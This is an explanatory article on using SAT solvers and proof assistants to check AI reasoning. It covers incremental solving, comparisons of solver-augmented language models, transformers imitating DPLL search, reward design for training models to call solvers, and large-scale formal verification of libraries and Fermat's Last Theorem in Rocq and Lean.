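Later queries in a trace repeat most of the earlier ones. A checker that restarts the solver at every step has to load 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 step formulas for a 50-step trace. Incremental solving keeps the solver running, so it loads each step once and can reuse learned clauses.

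The negated conclusion must apply to only one test. To test r in the refund argument, the checker adds a new atom g and the clause ¬g ∨ ¬r, then has the solver search for a solution in which g is true. Propagation gives ¬r, ¬c and d, and then leads to the conflict. Working backwards from the conflict, the solver learns the clause r, which follows from the four premises without the test clause. The checker then sets g to false permanently, which makes the test clause true, so it has no effect on later tests.

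The solver keeps r and can use it to check later steps that depend on the refund. A learned clause that depended on the test would contain ¬g, so it would have no effect once the test was withdrawn. A checker can give each step of the trace its own atom like g, so it can withdraw any step the model revises.

Incremental solving avoids repeated work, but it doesn't shorten an inherently long refutation or reduce the time spent on translation.

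### Leaving the search to the model

A model could skip the solver and reason through the cases in writing. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models …* (2026), Wang, Seggoju and Paschke compared this with translating the problem once and running a solver. On three standard collections, the solver improved the accuracy of strong 2025 models by less than one percentage point.

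The difference was larger on invented problems that needed 14 to 17 inference steps. Models with a solver kept 76.7% of their accuracy at this depth, compared with 62.2% for models without one. The rules had the form "if A and B, then C", which unit propagation handles easily at any depth, so the solver's search can't explain the loss of accuracy. The loss probably came from faulty translations. When a translation had invalid syntax, the system guessed an answer at random.

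These figures could understate the advantage of using a solver. While building the problems, Wang and colleagues discarded any for which a language model, reading the text directly, gave a different answer from the solver. This removed mistakes in the wording, but it must also have removed some problems that were hard for a model without a solver.

In principle, a transformer can carry out the search itself by imitating DPLL in its chain of thought. Pan and colleagues proved in 2024 that for any limits on the numbers of atoms and clauses, some transformer can decide every 3-SAT formula within those limits this way. Seven layers are enough, and with p atoms the chain has at most p × 2^(p+1) steps, or about 42 million for 20 atoms. The number of clauses doesn't affect this bound, because the transformer checks all the clauses in one step. For most formulas the researchers tested, the chain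 stayed within 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, which is about 485 for 20 atoms.

The proof uses different weights for each formula size, and small errors in the attention mechanism keep a fixed set of weights from working on ever larger formulas. Similarly, models that Pan and colleagues trained on such chains could handle new kinds of formula when the number of atoms had appeared in training, but did poorly when the number was new.

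Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, studied a smaller part of the task. A conventional program did the propagation and exposed the conflicts, while a transformer with about six million parameters chose the next atom and value and decided when to backtrack. The decision to backtrack should depend only on the current assignment, but a transformer trained on complete search records could decide differently for the same assignment, depending on the path that led to it.

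Phua and colleagues fixed this by restricting the model's attention so that, at each decision, it could read the original problem and the current position but not the earlier decisions. Two identical positions then always led to the same decision.

When the model also had to do the propagation, it solved almost nothing. Recognizing a hopeless position before a conflict appears also remained an open problem. Every 3-SAT formula in the tests had a solution, and the model succeeded if it found one. To approve a step, a checker instead needs a refutation that covers every case, and these tests don't show whether the model could produce one.

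### Training models to use a solver

Sun and Meel trained models to call solvers while they reason. Their first training set covers 16 tasks, nine of them from Richard Karp's list of NP-complete problems. They generated the reference answers by running a solver and discarded every case where it timed out, so the set leaves out the problems most affected by the exponential worst case.

In the second stage, the model earns rewards on puzzles that a program generated from known formulas:

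| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answer in the required format | 0.1 |
| Correct answer | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong answer | slightly below −1 |
| Program runs and uses the required solver | 0.1 |
| Formula equivalent to the original | 1 |

Guessing between yes and no loses slightly on average, so a model that can't work out the answer scores better by admitting it. A correct answer from a wrong formula scores at most 1.2, compared with 2.2 if the formula is right too. This reward for translation requires a reference formula, which a policy or an ordinary trace doesn't have. Sun and Meel report substantial gains on puzzles like those in training and on different ones.

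Ganguly and colleagues started with attempts by a teacher model that wasn't given the answers. They kept those that reached the correct answer and contained a working solver program that passed automatic checks for trivial or unrelated formulas. They then trained their models first to imitate these attempts and then to favor them over weaker ones.

Across 7,254 problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%. Its solver calls per attempt fell from 4.10 to 2.52, and its token use fell from 18,970 to 12,720. The largest model's accuracy rose from 99.1% to 99.5%, and its calls fell from 1.90 to 1.58.

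Running the untrained model more often worked less well than training it. On 180 held-out problems, going from one attempt to 16 raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 65.7% to 91.1%, but lowered the chance that all the attempts were correct from 65.7% to 13.9%. Four attempts by the trained model did better than those 16 on both measures and used about 15% as many tokens.

The 97.0% figure comes from a broad collection that includes trivia and reading comprehension, where search hardly matters. On five hard held-out sets, the trained four-billion-parameter model averaged 60.3%. When Ganguly and colleagues trained it on the final answers without the solver programs, it averaged 40.7%, so much of the benefit comes from learning to write the programs.

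### Ways to raise the limit

Symmetry breaking removes cases that differ only in their labels. In the seating formula with eleven passengers, the ten seats are interchangeable, so we can call whichever seat passenger 1 has seat 1. Passenger 2 has a different seat, which we can call seat 2, and so on until no seat is left for passenger 11. This replaces 10! = 3,628,800 ways of seating the first ten passengers with one. The method helps much less if the seats differ, for example because some passengers have paid for a window seat. It also helps little with large random formulas, which have almost no symmetry.

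Dividing the cases among many machines works on a wider range of formulas but gains less. A thousand machines are at most about a thousand times as fast as one. If each additional atom doubles the work, they can handle only ten more atoms in the same time. If each atom multiplies the work by 1.307, as with the PPSZ algorithm, they can handle about 26 more.

A stronger proof system can shorten the proof, as reasoning with sums does for the seating formula. But the solver must receive the limits on seats as sums or recover them from clauses, so the choice of translation can affect the running time. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997 that some other formulas are still exponentially hard for solvers that reason with sums.

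### Proofs that models write and small programs check

Proof assistants support much stronger reasoning, including induction, but someone has to find the proof. In May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was still too expensive for most production use. Language models now do some of this work on a large scale.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where an existing test program feeds input to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether the program exits normally on inputs under 64 megabytes,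 without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no program could try them one by one. A proof by induction avoids this by showing, for example, that if a loop has handled every byte so far safely, it will handle the next byte safely too.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. The proof for a compiled program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. During the work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that automated testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

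In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic puts the total at about six billion output tokens, or roughly 460 per line of the finished proof. Lean can check the result without relying on the model that wrote it, but it can't guarantee that a model will prove the next theorem, or do so within a given number of tokens.

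A checked proof also doesn't show that the specification is right. The proofs for the 123 libraries assume a formal model of the processor and of Linux, and they don't show that the libraries produce correct results. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and modeling. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of programming tasks in Lean, and found that the reference specification was arguably wrong in 80 of its 161 entries, although the benchmark's creators had accepted all of them.
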